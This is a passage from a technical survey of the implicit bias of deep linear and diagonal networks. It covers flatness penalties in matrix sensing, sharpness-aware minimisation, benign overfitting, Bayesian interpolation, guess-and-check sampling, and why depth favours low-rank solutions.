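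The model itself cannot be used to test this, because its features are free variables attached to the training examples and so it makes no predictions for new inputs. Garrod and colleagues instead used ResNet-20, a standard image network, with one to eight fully connected ReLU layers added at the end, and trained it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Effective rank fell as they added layers, more strongly on the digits, and generally rose when they widened those layers.

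Across 45 of the digit models, those with lower effective rank tended to generalise worse. This is weak evidence that low rank was the cause, because the models also differed in the depth and width of their added layers, either of which could affect generalisation in other ways. The paper acknowledges that the relationship is not absolute and that a formal link would need further modelling. Networks of the same size can end at quite different ranks, so a cleaner test would compare runs that differ only in their random starting weights.

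## Do the flattest interpolating solutions generalise, at every depth?

Flatness can affect generalisation only if different interpolating solutions compute different functions. When they do, whether the flattest ones generalise depends on the architecture and the data. When a fully connected linear network has to recover a low-rank matrix from enough random measurements, the interpolating solution with the lowest Hessian trace generalises well, and it is nearly the same matrix at every depth of two or more layers. In a diagonal network, the flattest solution is sparse with two layers but becomes less sparse with each additional layer.

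### From curvature to a penalty on the function

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, study matrix sensing. The end-to-end matrix W has d_L rows and d_0 columns, and measurement i is ⟨X_i, W⟩, where X_i holds known weights. At an interpolating solution every error is zero, so the curvature comes only from the slopes of the predictions:

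Hessian trace = (2/n) Σ_i |gradient of prediction i|².

Let A_k and B_k again be the products of the layers after and before layer k. The gradient of ⟨X_i, W⟩ with respect to layer k is A_k^T X_i B_k^T, so

Hessian trace = (2/n) Σ_i Σ_k ‖A_k^T X_i B_k^T‖².

Many settings of the weights give the same W. The lowest trace among them depends only on W and the measurements, so choosing the flattest interpolating solution amounts to minimising a penalty on W. Nobody has a general formula for this penalty with three or more layers, but it simplifies if the measurements have the restricted isometry property. The (r, δ) version of this property requires that

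(1 − δ)‖Z‖² ≤ (1/n) Σ_i ⟨X_i, Z⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖²

for every matrix Z of rank at most r, where ‖Z‖ is the Frobenius norm. The measurements then preserve the size of every low-rank matrix to within a fraction δ. If the entries of each X_i are independent standard normal numbers, or random signs, a number of measurements on the order of r(d_0 + d_L) is enough for any fixed δ, with high probability.

The penalty needs only the rank-one version. Each entry of A_k^T X_i B_k^T has the form a^T X_i b, which is the measurement of the rank-one matrix a b^T. Its average square is therefore |a|²|b|², to within δ. Adding up the entries shows that the Hessian trace is within a fraction δ of

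2 (‖A_1‖²‖B_1‖² + ... + ‖A_L‖²‖B_L‖²).

For white data that determine the whole matrix, the Hessian trace equals this expression exactly, so the earlier formula for its lowest value carries over. With N for the nuclear norm of W, and up to a fraction δ,

lowest Hessian trace ≈ 2L (d_0 d_L)^(1/L) N^(2−2/L).

(Gatmiry and colleagues drop the factor of 2 partway through their derivation.) The formula therefore holds even when there are far fewer measurements than entries in W.

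### Nearly the same matrix at every depth

With one layer, the power of N is zero, so every W that fits is equally flat. With two or more, the penalty rises with N, so the flattest solution has close to the lowest nuclear norm of any matrix that fits the data. The proof gives

N ≤ ((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))^(L/(2L−2)) × lowest nuclear norm.

For δ = 0.1, the factor is 1.22 with two layers, 1.16 with three and 1.11 with very many. The guarantee tightens slightly with depth because N enters the penalty with a higher power, but this does not mean that deeper networks generalise better.

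By contrast, under gradient flow from small weights, three-layer networks recover low-rank matrices from fewer observations than two-layer networks do, often by finding matrices with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank. A bias towards a low Hessian trace would not produce this advantage, at least when the restricted isometry property holds.

### How many measurements the flattest solution needs

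A natural baseline is the interpolating matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm, which a single layer finds if it starts at zero. With normally distributed measurements, this matrix is the projection of the true matrix M onto n random directions, so it captures a fraction n/(d_0 d_L) of the squared size of M on average. Its expected squared error is

(1 − n/(d_0 d_L)) ‖M‖².

Getting this below 10 per cent of ‖M‖² takes at least 90 per cent as many measurements as the matrix has entries.

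For the interpolating solution with the lowest Hessian trace, Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most a constant times

((d_0 + d_L)/n) N_M² (ln n)³,

where N_M is the nuclear norm of M. If M has rank r, N_M² is at most r‖M‖², so apart from logarithms the required number of measurements is on the order of r(d_0 + d_L). For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank 5, that is 10,000 instead of about a million. Neither depth nor the width of the hidden layers appears in the bound. It describes how the error scales and is too loose to predict its size, since (ln n)³ is already about 780 at n = 10,000.

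With two layers, the result is stronger. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, prove that the flattest solution is exactly M, with high probability, once the number of random measurements exceeds a constant times r times the larger dimension. Their flatness measure weights the two layers' curvatures to allow for different numbers of rows and columns, and for square matrices it is proportional to the Hessian trace. They prove a similar result for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs and whose output weights are fixed. For deeper networks, Gatmiry and colleagues only approximate the penalty, so their proof limits the error but doesn't show that it is zero.

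These results assume noiseless measurements. If the measurements contain noise, every interpolating solution fits that noise too. Ding and colleagues therefore choose the flattest solution among those whose remaining error is no larger than the noise, and show that its accuracy improves at the best possible rate as the number of measurements grows.

### Training with noisy labels

Gatmiry and colleagues tested the theory on networks of two, three, five and ten layers. The target M was a 60-by-60 matrix of rank 3, which has 3,600 entries but only 351 degrees of freedom. They trained the networks on 600 random measurements of M. The matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm that fits these measurements would have an expected squared error of five sixths of ‖M‖².

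They compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a version that adds fresh noise to the labels at every step, which keeps lowering the Hessian trace after the network has fitted the data. With label noise, the Hessian trace and the nuclear norm fell together, the nuclear norm approached its lowest possible value, and the test loss dropped sharply. Without label noise, the networks also fitted the data but had a much larger test loss. This is good evidence for the theory because only the noise differed between the two methods.

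The networks trained without label noise also improved at times. Their training loss occasionally spiked even after falling to about 10^−12, and once it recovered, the Hessian trace, nuclear norm and test loss were all lower than before the spike. Gatmiry and colleagues have no complete explanation for this. Self-stabilisation, in which oscillations across a valley in the loss push the weights towards its flatter parts, would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

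### When the measurements miss some low-rank matrices

Matrix completion lacks the restricted isometry property, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank one but all its measurements are zero.

For two layers, an exact formula holds whatever the measurements are:

lowest Hessian trace = 4 × nuclear norm of P^(1/2) W Q^(1/2),

where P is the average of X_i X_i^T and Q the average of X_i^T X_i. In matrix completion, P and Q are diagonal and record how many entries of each row and column are observed. Flatness therefore penalises a nuclear norm that gives more weight to frequently observed rows and columns. Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery in this case, and need more entries than minimising the ordinary nuclear norm would. In their simulations, however, the two methods recovered the matrix exactly about equally often.

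Razin and Cohen's counterexample shows that the flattest solution can differ from the one gradient flow finds. The 2 × 2 matrix W has known entries w_12 = w_21 = 1 and w_22 = 0, and a missing entry w_11 = x. The first row and column each have one observed entry, and the second row and column each have two, so up to a constant factor P^(1/2) W Q^(1/2) has rows (x, √2) and (√2, 0). Its nuclear norm is √(x² + 8), so the flattest two-layer solution has x = 0. Gradient flow from a small balanced initialisation with a positive determinant instead sends x to infinity.

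A single measurement can even reverse the preference for low rank. Gatmiry and colleagues find the exact penalty for this case at every depth. If the measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries of W, and W is symmetric with eigenvalues λ_i, then

lowest Hessian trace = 2L Σ |λ_i|^(2−2/L).

Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix must satisfy w_11 + w_22 = 2. With two layers, the identity and the rank-one matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 0 are equally flat. With three layers, the sum is 2 for the identity and 2.52 for the rank-one matrix, so the flattest solution has full rank. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the success of deep networks may therefore depend closely on the dataset's properties.

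### Diagonal networks lose their preference for sparsity

In a diagonal network with one output, the trace is a sum over the coefficients β_i, and the formula for one weight per layer applies to each term. If D_i is the mean square of input i,

lowest Hessian trace = 2L (D_1|β_1|^(2−2/L) + D_2|β_2|^(2−2/L) + ...).

With two layers, this is a weighted sum of absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. The power rises to 4/3 with three layers, 3/2 with four and 1.8 with ten, and approaches 2, the power in the Euclidean norm, as depth increases. Once the power exceeds 1, the penalty has zero slope at zero, so making an inactive coefficient slightly nonzero barely increases it. If that allows a larger coefficient to shrink, the total penalty falls.

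Ding and colleagues derived this penalty and argued from it that depth may harm the generalisation of flat solutions. They tested this on vectors of 1,000 coefficients, one to five of them nonzero, using 21 to 105 random measurements. With two layers, the minimiser of the penalty was exactly the true vector, but its error grew considerably as they increased the depth to ten. They minimised the penalty directly instead of training networks, so the experiment shows which solutions are flattest but not whether training finds them.

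Large steps can lead training to solutions where a penalty of this kind is small. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that if the inputs do not average to zero, the weighted sum of absolute values is bounded at any minimum where gradient descent is stable. Large steps can therefore lead to a sparse solution even when gradient flow from the same initialisation would stay in the lazy regime.

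A short calculation shows why the average input matters. Let μ_i be the average of input i. The sharpness at an interpolating solution is at least twice the squared length of the average gradient of the output, which is at least L Σ μ_i²|β_i|^(2−2/L). Since stability requires a sharpness of at most 2/η,

Σ μ_i² |β_i|^(2−2/L) ≤ 1/(Lη).

With two layers, this limits a weighted sum of absolute values. With more layers, the exponent on those values rises, as it does for the Hessian trace, so the limit favours sparse solutions less.

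### An example with three coefficients

Take two training examples with inputs (1, ½, ½) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2) and targets 1 and 0. Each coefficient multiplies a column of this table of inputs, and the columns (1, 0), (½, √3/2) and (½, −√3/2) all have length 1. The solutions that fit exactly are

β = (1 − t, t, t)

for any number t. The sparsest is (1, 0, 0), at t = 0.

Because the columns are equally long, the lowest Hessian trace at a given t is proportional to

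|1 − t|^(2−2/L) + 2|t|^(2−2/L).

With two layers, this is lowest at t = 0. With more, setting the derivative to zero gives ((1 − t)/t)^(1−2/L) = 2, so

t = 1/(1 + 2^(L/(L−2))).

The table compares this with the values of t that have the lowest sharpness and that gradient flow approaches from tiny equal weights.

| Value of t | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 10 | L → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Hessian trace | 0 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 0.30 | 1/3 |
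| Lowest sharpness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Gradient flow from tiny weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As depth increases, the flattest solution, meaning the one with the lowest trace, moves from the sparsest fit towards (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Gradient flow from a small start still finds the sparsest fit, because its limit minimises the sum of absolute values at every depth from two layers up. Adding layers can therefore move the flattest solution away from the one that training finds.

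With three layers, the trace at the flattest solution (t = 1/9) is only 4 per cent below the trace at the sparsest (t = 0), but with ten layers the gap is 24 per cent. Whether the flattest solution generalises depends on the true coefficients. If they are (1, 0, 0), its squared error on new white inputs is 3t², which is 0.04 with three layers and approaches 0.33 as depth increases. If they are (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), the flattest solutions of deeper networks are more accurate.

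The result for gradient flow with three or more layers also depends on the starting weights being equal. Zhao and colleagues showed that unequal starting weights give each coefficient its own threshold, and the penalty weights each coefficient by that threshold. If the first coefficient's threshold exceeds the sum of the other two, gradient flow approaches (0, 1, 1) instead.

Even with two layers, minimising sharpness selects a different solution from minimising the Hessian trace. The Hessian has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, one for each training example. They are 2 and 0 at t = 0, and both are 1.5 at t = 1/2, so spreading the coefficients evenly lowers the largest eigenvalue but raises the sum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) makes the same point about two-layer diagonal networks, using average and worst-case measures of sharpness. Its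 experiment used 200 such networks, trained with various step sizes and starting weights on a sparse problem with 200 coefficients. In this setting, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values predicts generalisation, but the two sharpness measures capture different properties of the coefficients.

Even with only two layers, unequal inputs can make the flattest solution differ from the one reached by gradient flow, which favours sparsity. For a single example with input (2, 1) and target 2, gradient flow from small initial weights approaches (1, 0). For a given β, the lowest trace is proportional to 4|β_1| + |β_2|, so the flattest solution is (0, 2). The loss is more sensitive to the weights on the larger input, so flatter solutions rely more on the smaller one.

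### Why off-diagonal weights matter

A fully connected network whose layers are all diagonal computes the same function as a diagonal network. But its Hessian also includes derivatives with respect to the off-diagonal weights, which can contribute to the curvature even though those weights are zero.

Suppose the layers before layer k amplify signal j by b_j, and the layers after it amplify signal i by a_i. Raising layer k's off-diagonal weight from j to i slightly above zero passes some of signal j into signal i, and changes the end-to-end entry w_ij at a rate of a_i b_j. If the measurements preserve the size of rank-one matrices, this weight adds about 2a_i²b_j² to the trace. A diagonal network has no such weights, so its trace includes only the terms with i = j.

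Compare two 2-by-2 end-to-end matrices, one with diagonal entries 2 and 0 and the other with 1 and 1. Both have a nuclear norm of 2. With white data, their lowest Hessian traces are:

| | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal network, entries 2 and 0 | 8 | 15.1 | 69.6 |
| Diagonal network, entries 1 and 1 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| Fully connected network, either matrix | 16 | 24 | 80 |

In the diagonal network, the matrix with two active signals becomes increasingly flat relative to the matrix with one as depth increases. In the fully connected network, the extra terms for passing one active signal into another exactly cancel this advantage, so the two matrices are equally flat at every depth.

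The extra terms arise only if the measurements depend on the off-diagonal entries of W. They vanished when the only measurement was the sum of the diagonal entries, so the penalty had the same form as in a diagonal network.

### When flatness cannot distinguish functions

Mulayoff and Michaeli pointed out that, in ordinary regression with inputs that do not span the input space, flatness does not determine which of the possible functions a fully connected network will learn. In the three-coefficient data, changing the first layer along (−1, 1, 1) does not affect any training prediction, so the solutions for all values of t are equally flat. This includes t = −100, which gives the coefficients (101, −100, −100). Gradient flow in this network, started from vanishingly small weights, leads to t = 1/3 at every depth.

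A diagonal network has no such fixed direction. Changing a first-layer weight changes the coefficient of its input by an amount that depends on the later weights for that input. A change to the first-layer weights that preserves the training predictions at one setting of the later layers alters them at another, so the curvature can vary with t.

Matrix sensing avoids the problem in another way. Changing the first layer by a rank-one matrix c v^T changes W by a matrix of rank at most one. Under the restricted isometry property with δ below 1, any nonzero change of rank one alters at least one measurement. In ordinary regression, such a change leaves the outputs on the training inputs the same if v is perpendicular to every input. Gatmiry and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not cover ordinary regression with fewer examples than input dimensions, where a flattest solution can generalise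 arbitrarily badly.

### Training methods that look for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, is designed to find flat solutions directly. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for a certain class of problems in diagonal networks, SAM always reaches a solution with better generalisation properties than gradient descent does, but they consider convergence to flat minima an incomplete explanation of SAM's success.

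Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analyse a version that perturbs the weights randomly instead. They assume white inputs and data that determine every coefficient. For one coefficient with target τ and product p, adding independent normal noise of standard deviation ρ to each weight raises the average loss to

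(τ − p)² + (w_1² + ρ²) ... (w_L² + ρ²) − p².

For small ρ, the added term at a minimum of the loss is about ρ²/2 times the Hessian trace. Clara and colleagues prove that the noise quickly balances the layers, which gives the lowest trace possible for the matrix the layers compute. The noise also shrinks the coefficients and sets small ones to zero.

When this formula is minimised with equal weights and ρ = 0.1, positive targets always become zero if they are below 0.01 with two layers, about 0.003 with three, or about 0.0007 with four. A target of 1 shrinks by about 0.01 with two layers, 0.02 with three and 0.03 with four. At a fixed noise level, a deeper network therefore removes fewer small coefficients and shrinks large ones more, as expected from the rising power in the penalty.

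In classification, the loss has no finite minimum, so sharpness-aware minimisation cannot converge to the flattest one. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies the method's implicit bias in diagonal networks trained with the logistic loss. With one layer, the method converges in the same direction as gradient descent, that of the maximum-margin separator. With two or more layers, its behaviour can differ greatly, even on a single example with positive features μ_1, μ_2, ... and label 1.

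One variant moves every weight by the same amount ρ. If all the weights for feature j start at α_j, they grow at a rate proportional to μ_j(w − ρ)^(L−1) instead of μ_j w^(L−1). A coefficient whose weights start below ρ stays bounded, and among the others the one with the largest

μ_j (α_j − ρ)^(L−2)

eventually dominates. With two layers the power is zero, so the largest feature whose weights start above ρ wins. With three or more, the starting weights matter too. Take features 1 and 2, starting weights 2.5 and 1.5, and ρ = 1. Two layers select the larger feature. With three layers, the scores are 1.5 and 1, so the smaller feature wins, although gradient flow from the same three-layer start (ρ = 0) would select the larger.

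The more common variant limits the total distance that all the weights move together. With two layers, Moon and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to zero and the direction converges, the limit is the same as for gradient descent. The route there is different. Apart from a common factor, coefficient j grows at the rate

2μ_j (1 − ρμ_j/g),

where g is the length of the gradient, up to the same factor, and grows with the weights. When the weights are small, the second term holds back the largest features most. With features 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, ρ = 1 and all weights starting at 0.4, the five coefficients took the lead one after another, from the smallest feature to the largest. If the weights start above about 0.77, the largest feature grows fastest from the outset. If they start below about 0.2, every coefficient shrinks to zero and the network never fits the example.

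Experiments with several examples and with deeper diagonal networks showed similar behaviour. Moon and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and mapped which pixels influenced the predictions. Faint and background pixels had more influence in networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation than in those trained with gradient descent, where the strokes of the digits had the most influence.

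## Does added depth lower test error in deep linear networks?

Added depth lowers test error when the true end-to-end matrix has low rank and the data don't fully determine it. In ordinary regression, depth doesn't change test error when the first layer starts at zero, and it never reduces the harm from fitting noisy labels exactly. Gradient descent only partly explains the bias toward low rank, because even random weights usually give an end-to-end matrix close to rank one when the network is much deeper than it is wide.

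### Fitting noise does the same harm at every depth

When a network fits every label exactly, including the noise, in a regression with more input features than examples, its coefficients are the sum of a part within the span of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them. Only the first part affects the training predictions, and the only vector in the span that fits all the labels is the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Every interpolating solution is therefore this minimum-norm fit plus a vector perpendicular to the training inputs.

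The bound on test error in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2022) relies on the fact that label noise distorts the minimum-norm fit, which is the same whatever the depth, starting weights or training method. Extra layers therefore cannot reduce the effect of this noise any more than a single layer does.

A single-layer linear network can sometimes fit noisy labels exactly with little increase in test error. Suppose that most of the d inputs have a small variance ε, and that the n labels contain noise of variance s². Fitting the noise takes coefficients with a squared length of about ns²/(εd). On a new input, these coefficients cause a squared error of ε times that, or s²n/d. With a hundred times as many low-variance inputs as examples, the network fits all the noise but adds only about 1 per cent of the noise variance to its test error.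 *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) proves that fitting the labels exactly is nearly harmless only when there are many low-variance directions. Chatterji and Long show that deep linear networks can achieve essentially the same error bound under similar conditions.

Depth can change only the part of the trained network perpendicular to the training inputs. Gradient flow never alters the perpendicular component of W_1, so this part of the trained network is W_L ... W_2 times that component's initial value. If the first layer starts at zero, this part is zero and the network learns the minimum-norm fit at every depth. Otherwise, it depends on both the random start and the trained later layers. The labels shape those later layers, so noise can have a second effect here, which Chatterji and Long include in a separate term of their bound.

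They bound this term for networks whose middle layers start at the identity. The bound vanishes as the first layer's starting scale α goes to zero. They report that it grows with depth, although one part contains the factor L²(α + 1/L)⁴, which falls until L is about 1/α and then rises. Another part grows in proportion to L because the proof requires the last layer to start larger in deeper networks. Since this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that deeper networks do worse.

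Chatterji and Long's simulations used only three-layer networks, so they do not test the effect of depth either. With 100 noisy examples, test error rose with the initial scale of the first or the last layer, and the solution approached the minimum-norm fit as either scale shrank. In three-layer ReLU networks, the first layer's scale had a similar effect but the last layer's had little. Chatterji and Long think extra linear layers could help in this setting only if the untrained network happened to resemble the true function.

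### Averaging over all the networks that fit

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, isolate the effect of the architecture by using Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Each weight is normally distributed with mean zero and, in the main case, a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Keeping only the networks that fit the data perfectly gives the posterior, which they calculate exactly for networks with one output, at any depth and width.

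The prior treats all directions alike, so the perpendicular part of the coefficients points in a uniformly random direction and averages to zero. The mean prediction is therefore the minimum-norm fit at every depth. Depth affects only the length of the perpendicular part. With one layer, this length is independent of the fitted part, so the data carry no information about it. With more layers, both parts contain the same later-layer factors, so a long fitted part makes a long perpendicular part more likely.

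In networks much wider than both their depth and the number of examples, the strength of this link depends on one number, the effective depth

λ = (L − 1) n / width.

Ten hidden layers, 1,000 examples and a width of 10,000 give λ = 1. Let φ = n/d be the fraction of input directions that the data cover, and let ν be the squared length of the minimum-norm fit divided by φ, which estimates the strength of the true signal. The perpendicular part then has squared length (1 − φ)ν/(1 + t), where t solves

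(1 + t) e^(λt) = ν.

The table gives ν/(1 + t) for a signal stronger than the prior value of 1 and for a weaker one.

| Effective depth λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal, ν = 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Weak signal, ν = 0.25 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Hanin and Zlokapa describe predictions at infinite depth as optimal in the sense that the network maximises the Bayesian evidence (the probability of the training labels under the prior), which is different from having the lowest test error. On white inputs, the perpendicular part adds its squared length to the expected error of a single network drawn from the posterior. Depth therefore lowers this error if the signal is weak and raises it if the signal is strong. Averaging the predictions of many networks removes the added error at every depth.

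Noise makes the deep posterior worse in another way. It lengthens the minimum-norm fit, which inflates ν and so lengthens the random part too. If the true coefficients have length 1 and the noise has variance s², the expected errors on white inputs are

- minimum-norm fit: (1 − φ) + s²φ/(1 − φ);
- one network from the infinitely deep posterior: 2(1 − φ) + s²/(1 − φ).

(Hanin and Zlokapa print 1/φ − φ instead of 2(1 − φ). Their expression would be right only if the noiseless minimum-norm fit had length 1, but its expected squared length is φ.) With noise, both errors grow without limit as the number of examples approaches the number of inputs, so depth does not remove this well-known peak in test error.

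### Guess and check

The Bayesian result cannot show a preference for low rank, because a network with one output has an end-to-end matrix of rank at most one. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with several outputs using a method called guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the weights from a prior until the training loss falls below a chosen threshold. The method uses no gradients, so any success must come from the architecture and the prior.

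The volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have far more volume, meaning probability under the prior, than those that do not. If this is true, guess and check should generalise.

Adding layers should help guess and check if it raises p, the share of all weight settings that compute the right function. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)^n, which is below e^(−tn). The expected share of settings that are wrong at least that often but still fit is therefore also below e^(−tn). Once t is well above ln(1/p)/n, this share is much smaller than p, so a network that fits is probably wrong on less than a fraction t of inputs. If one setting in a million is right, the likely error with 1,000 examples is a little over 1 per cent.

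### Wide networks do no better than chance

Alexander and colleagues study matrix sensing with an unknown low-rank matrix M. They measure test error along the directions in matrix space that are perpendicular to all the measurements.

Their first theorem keeps the depth fixed and lets the width grow. Among networks that fit the data, the probability of a low test error then converges to the probability for a single network drawn at random without regard to the data. For a normal prior, the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The theorem also covers nonlinear functions, such as tanh, whose output changes sign when the input does, but it does not cover ReLU.

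The proof uses the central limit theorem. Each entry of the end-to-end matrix is a sum over many hidden neurons, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent normal random variables. The measured directions are then independent of the unmeasured ones, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the unmeasured ones. The same independence makes Hanin and Zlokapa's posterior equal to the prior at λ = 0.

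Beating chance is a low standard, because always answering zero does so too. In the experiments described below, M is a 5-by-5 matrix of norm 1, so always answering zero gives an average squared error of about 0.04 per unmeasured direction. A random draw has this error plus its own variance of 0.2, for a total of 0.24.

Gradient descent does much better on such problems. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem that two-layer linear networks of any width recover M if their starting weights are very small, with a probability that approaches one as width grows. This gives the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent. The starting scale accounts for part of the gap. If guess and check also used a prior with tiny weights, a wide enough network that fitted the data would have an unmeasured part near zero, so its error would be near 0.04, but the network still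 would not recover M.

The theorem also requires a fixed training-loss threshold, so it leaves open whether a low enough threshold at each width would make guess and check generalise. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only under much stronger assumptions.

### Why a long product of random matrices is nearly rank one

In a product of k-by-k matrices whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance 1/k, each matrix multiplies the squared length of a vector by a random factor, the average of k squared standard normal numbers.

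Two perpendicular vectors span a parallelogram. Each matrix multiplies its area by the stretch of one vector times the stretch of the other, where the second stretch counts only the part perpendicular to the first vector. Counting only that part removes one dimension, so the square of the second stretch is a sum of only k − 1 squared normally distributed numbers, still divided by k.

After multiplication by many matrices, the length of a vector grows like the largest singular value σ_1 of the product, and the area of a parallelogram grows like σ_1σ_2. The second singular value therefore grows by a smaller factor per matrix than the first, and the difference compounds. The ratio σ_2/σ_1 typically halves with every matrix at width 2, but falls by about 13 per cent per matrix at width 5 and by only 0.5 per cent at width 100.

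The effect of depth therefore depends on its ratio to width. Hanin and Zlokapa estimate heuristically that the product of many random weight matrices has a rank of about the width divided by the number of hidden layers. A network of width 100 with 20 hidden layers would start near rank 5, while one of width 1,000 with ten hidden layers would have hardly any bias towards low rank before training.

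### Deep networks recover a rank-one matrix

The second theorem of Alexander and colleagues keeps the width fixed and lets the depth grow. It assumes that

- the network is linear and M has rank one and norm 1;
- the measurements have the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank two, to within a fraction δ;
- the prior is normal, with every draw rescaled so that the end-to-end matrix has norm 1.

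Given that a network fits the data, its test error is below the training threshold times a constant that depends only on δ, except with a probability of order 1/L. As depth increases and the threshold shrinks, guess and check recovers M perfectly.

To see why, suppose that a draw W has rank exactly one. Then W − M has rank at most two, and the restricted isometry property gives

‖W − M‖² ≤ training loss / (1 − δ).

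Any rank-one matrix that fits the measurements is therefore close to M. A draw that fits can be far from M only if it is not close to rank one, and the probability of such a draw falls at least as fast as 1/L. The probability of drawing a matrix that fits does not vanish with depth, because the singular vectors are still random and are sometimes close to those of M.

Two of the assumptions make the task easier. The true rank equals the rank that the prior favours, and the rescaling gives guess and check the correct norm in advance. The bound contains unspecified constants that depend on the width, so it gives no useful figure for a particular network.

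Alexander and colleagues tested both theorems on 5-by-5 matrices of rank one with 15 random measurements. They repeated each experiment eight times, with up to a billion draws per trial. In two-layer networks, guess and check got worse with width until it matched chance, while gradient descent from small weights did well at every width. In networks of width 5 with two to ten layers, guess and check improved with depth and approached gradient descent. The same trends appeared with tanh, with a variant of ReLU, in matrix completion, and without the rescaling.

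### What if the truth does not have low rank?

Suppose the true matrix is the 2-by-2 identity and the data contain only its diagonal. A rank-one completion must have w_12 w_21 = 1, so its squared errors on the two missing entries sum to at least 2. A single layer that starts at zero leaves both entries at zero and makes no error. Favouring low rank therefore increases the error here, and depth increases it further if it strengthens that preference.

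More measurements reduce this danger. If no matrix near rank one fits the data, guess and check must keep drawing until it samples a matrix of higher rank that does. Such draws become rarer as layers are added, so depth lengthens the search but does not necessarily make the result less accurate.

Alexander and colleagues also tried matrices of rank two, with 22 measurements. Guess and check still improved with depth, which is unsurprising because at width 5 the product of ten random matrices usually has a second singular value that is a sizeable fraction of the first. But gradient descent did worse at larger depths, because it found matrices with a lower effective rank than the true one. This suggests that gradient descent adds its own low-rank bias to that of the architecture. The deeper networks also started with larger weights in each layer, so the comparison does not fully isolate the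 effect of depth.

### Conflicting results in other networks

Alexander and colleagues summarise two sets of experiments on more general networks, which gave conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent, and that guess and check improved with width. Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in that comparison. In their own experiments, guess and check was worse than gradient descent, and greater width helped only gradient descent. Adding layers made both methods worse.

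Peleg and Hein's result on width agrees with the first theorem, but their result on depth is the opposite of what the second would suggest. This does not contradict the second theorem, which covers only linear networks with a rank-one target, because a general task need not have such a target. Peleg and Hein were cautious about the depth result because it conflicts with much other evidence that deep networks generalise better, and because it may reflect confounding factors.

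Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that guess and check can work in ReLU networks of any depth. They draw the weights uniformly from a bounded range and assume that a smaller network can represent the target. Many settings of the large network compute nearly the same function as the small one, which puts a lower limit on the share p. The fraction of inputs on which a random fitting network errs by more than a set tolerance is then at most about

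(small width × small depth × large width × large depth) / n,

up to constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 5 and depth 2 inside one of width 50 and depth 10, the numerator is 5,000, so the bound requires far more than 5,000 examples.

This bound gets looser as the large network gains layers, so it limits the harm from extra depth but doesn't show that depth helps. It does not contradict the theorem about wide networks, because it becomes vacuous as width grows with the number of examples fixed. Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong. Networks that fit these labels can still be right on most new inputs, but the bound then contains an extra term proportional to the number of wrong labels times the width of the large network.

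### Does gradient flow favour regions of high volume?

*Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* proposes that a kind of volume explains gradient flow's bias toward low rank, even though gradient flow does not sample weights at random. This volume is based on the distance between end-to-end matrices, defined as how far balanced weights have to move to turn one matrix into another. Unlike the volume in guess and check, it does not measure how many weight settings produce each matrix.

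With one weight per layer, changing the product σ by a small amount dσ moves the weights a distance of

dσ / (√L σ^(1−1/L)).

Small values of σ therefore take up more room in deeper networks. With one layer, the interval from 0.01 to 0.02 is as long as the interval from 1 to 1.01. With two layers it is 8 times as long, with three 17 times, with ten 45 times, and in the limit of infinite depth 70 times. For full matrices with distinct singular values, the density of volume is proportional to

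(σ_1 ... σ_d)^(−(1−1/L)) × the product of (σ_i^(2/L) − σ_j^(2/L)) over all pairs i < j.

With two or more layers, this density grows without bound as the smallest singular value approaches zero, so a large volume surrounds matrices that are close to low rank.

The growth equation for singular values contains the same information as the volume account, because its factor Lσ^(2−2/L) is one over the square of the distance in weight space per unit of σ. A singular value therefore grows slowly when a unit change in it corresponds to a large distance in weight space. The volume account adds to the growth equation only if it can predict which of several matrices of equal rank training will find.

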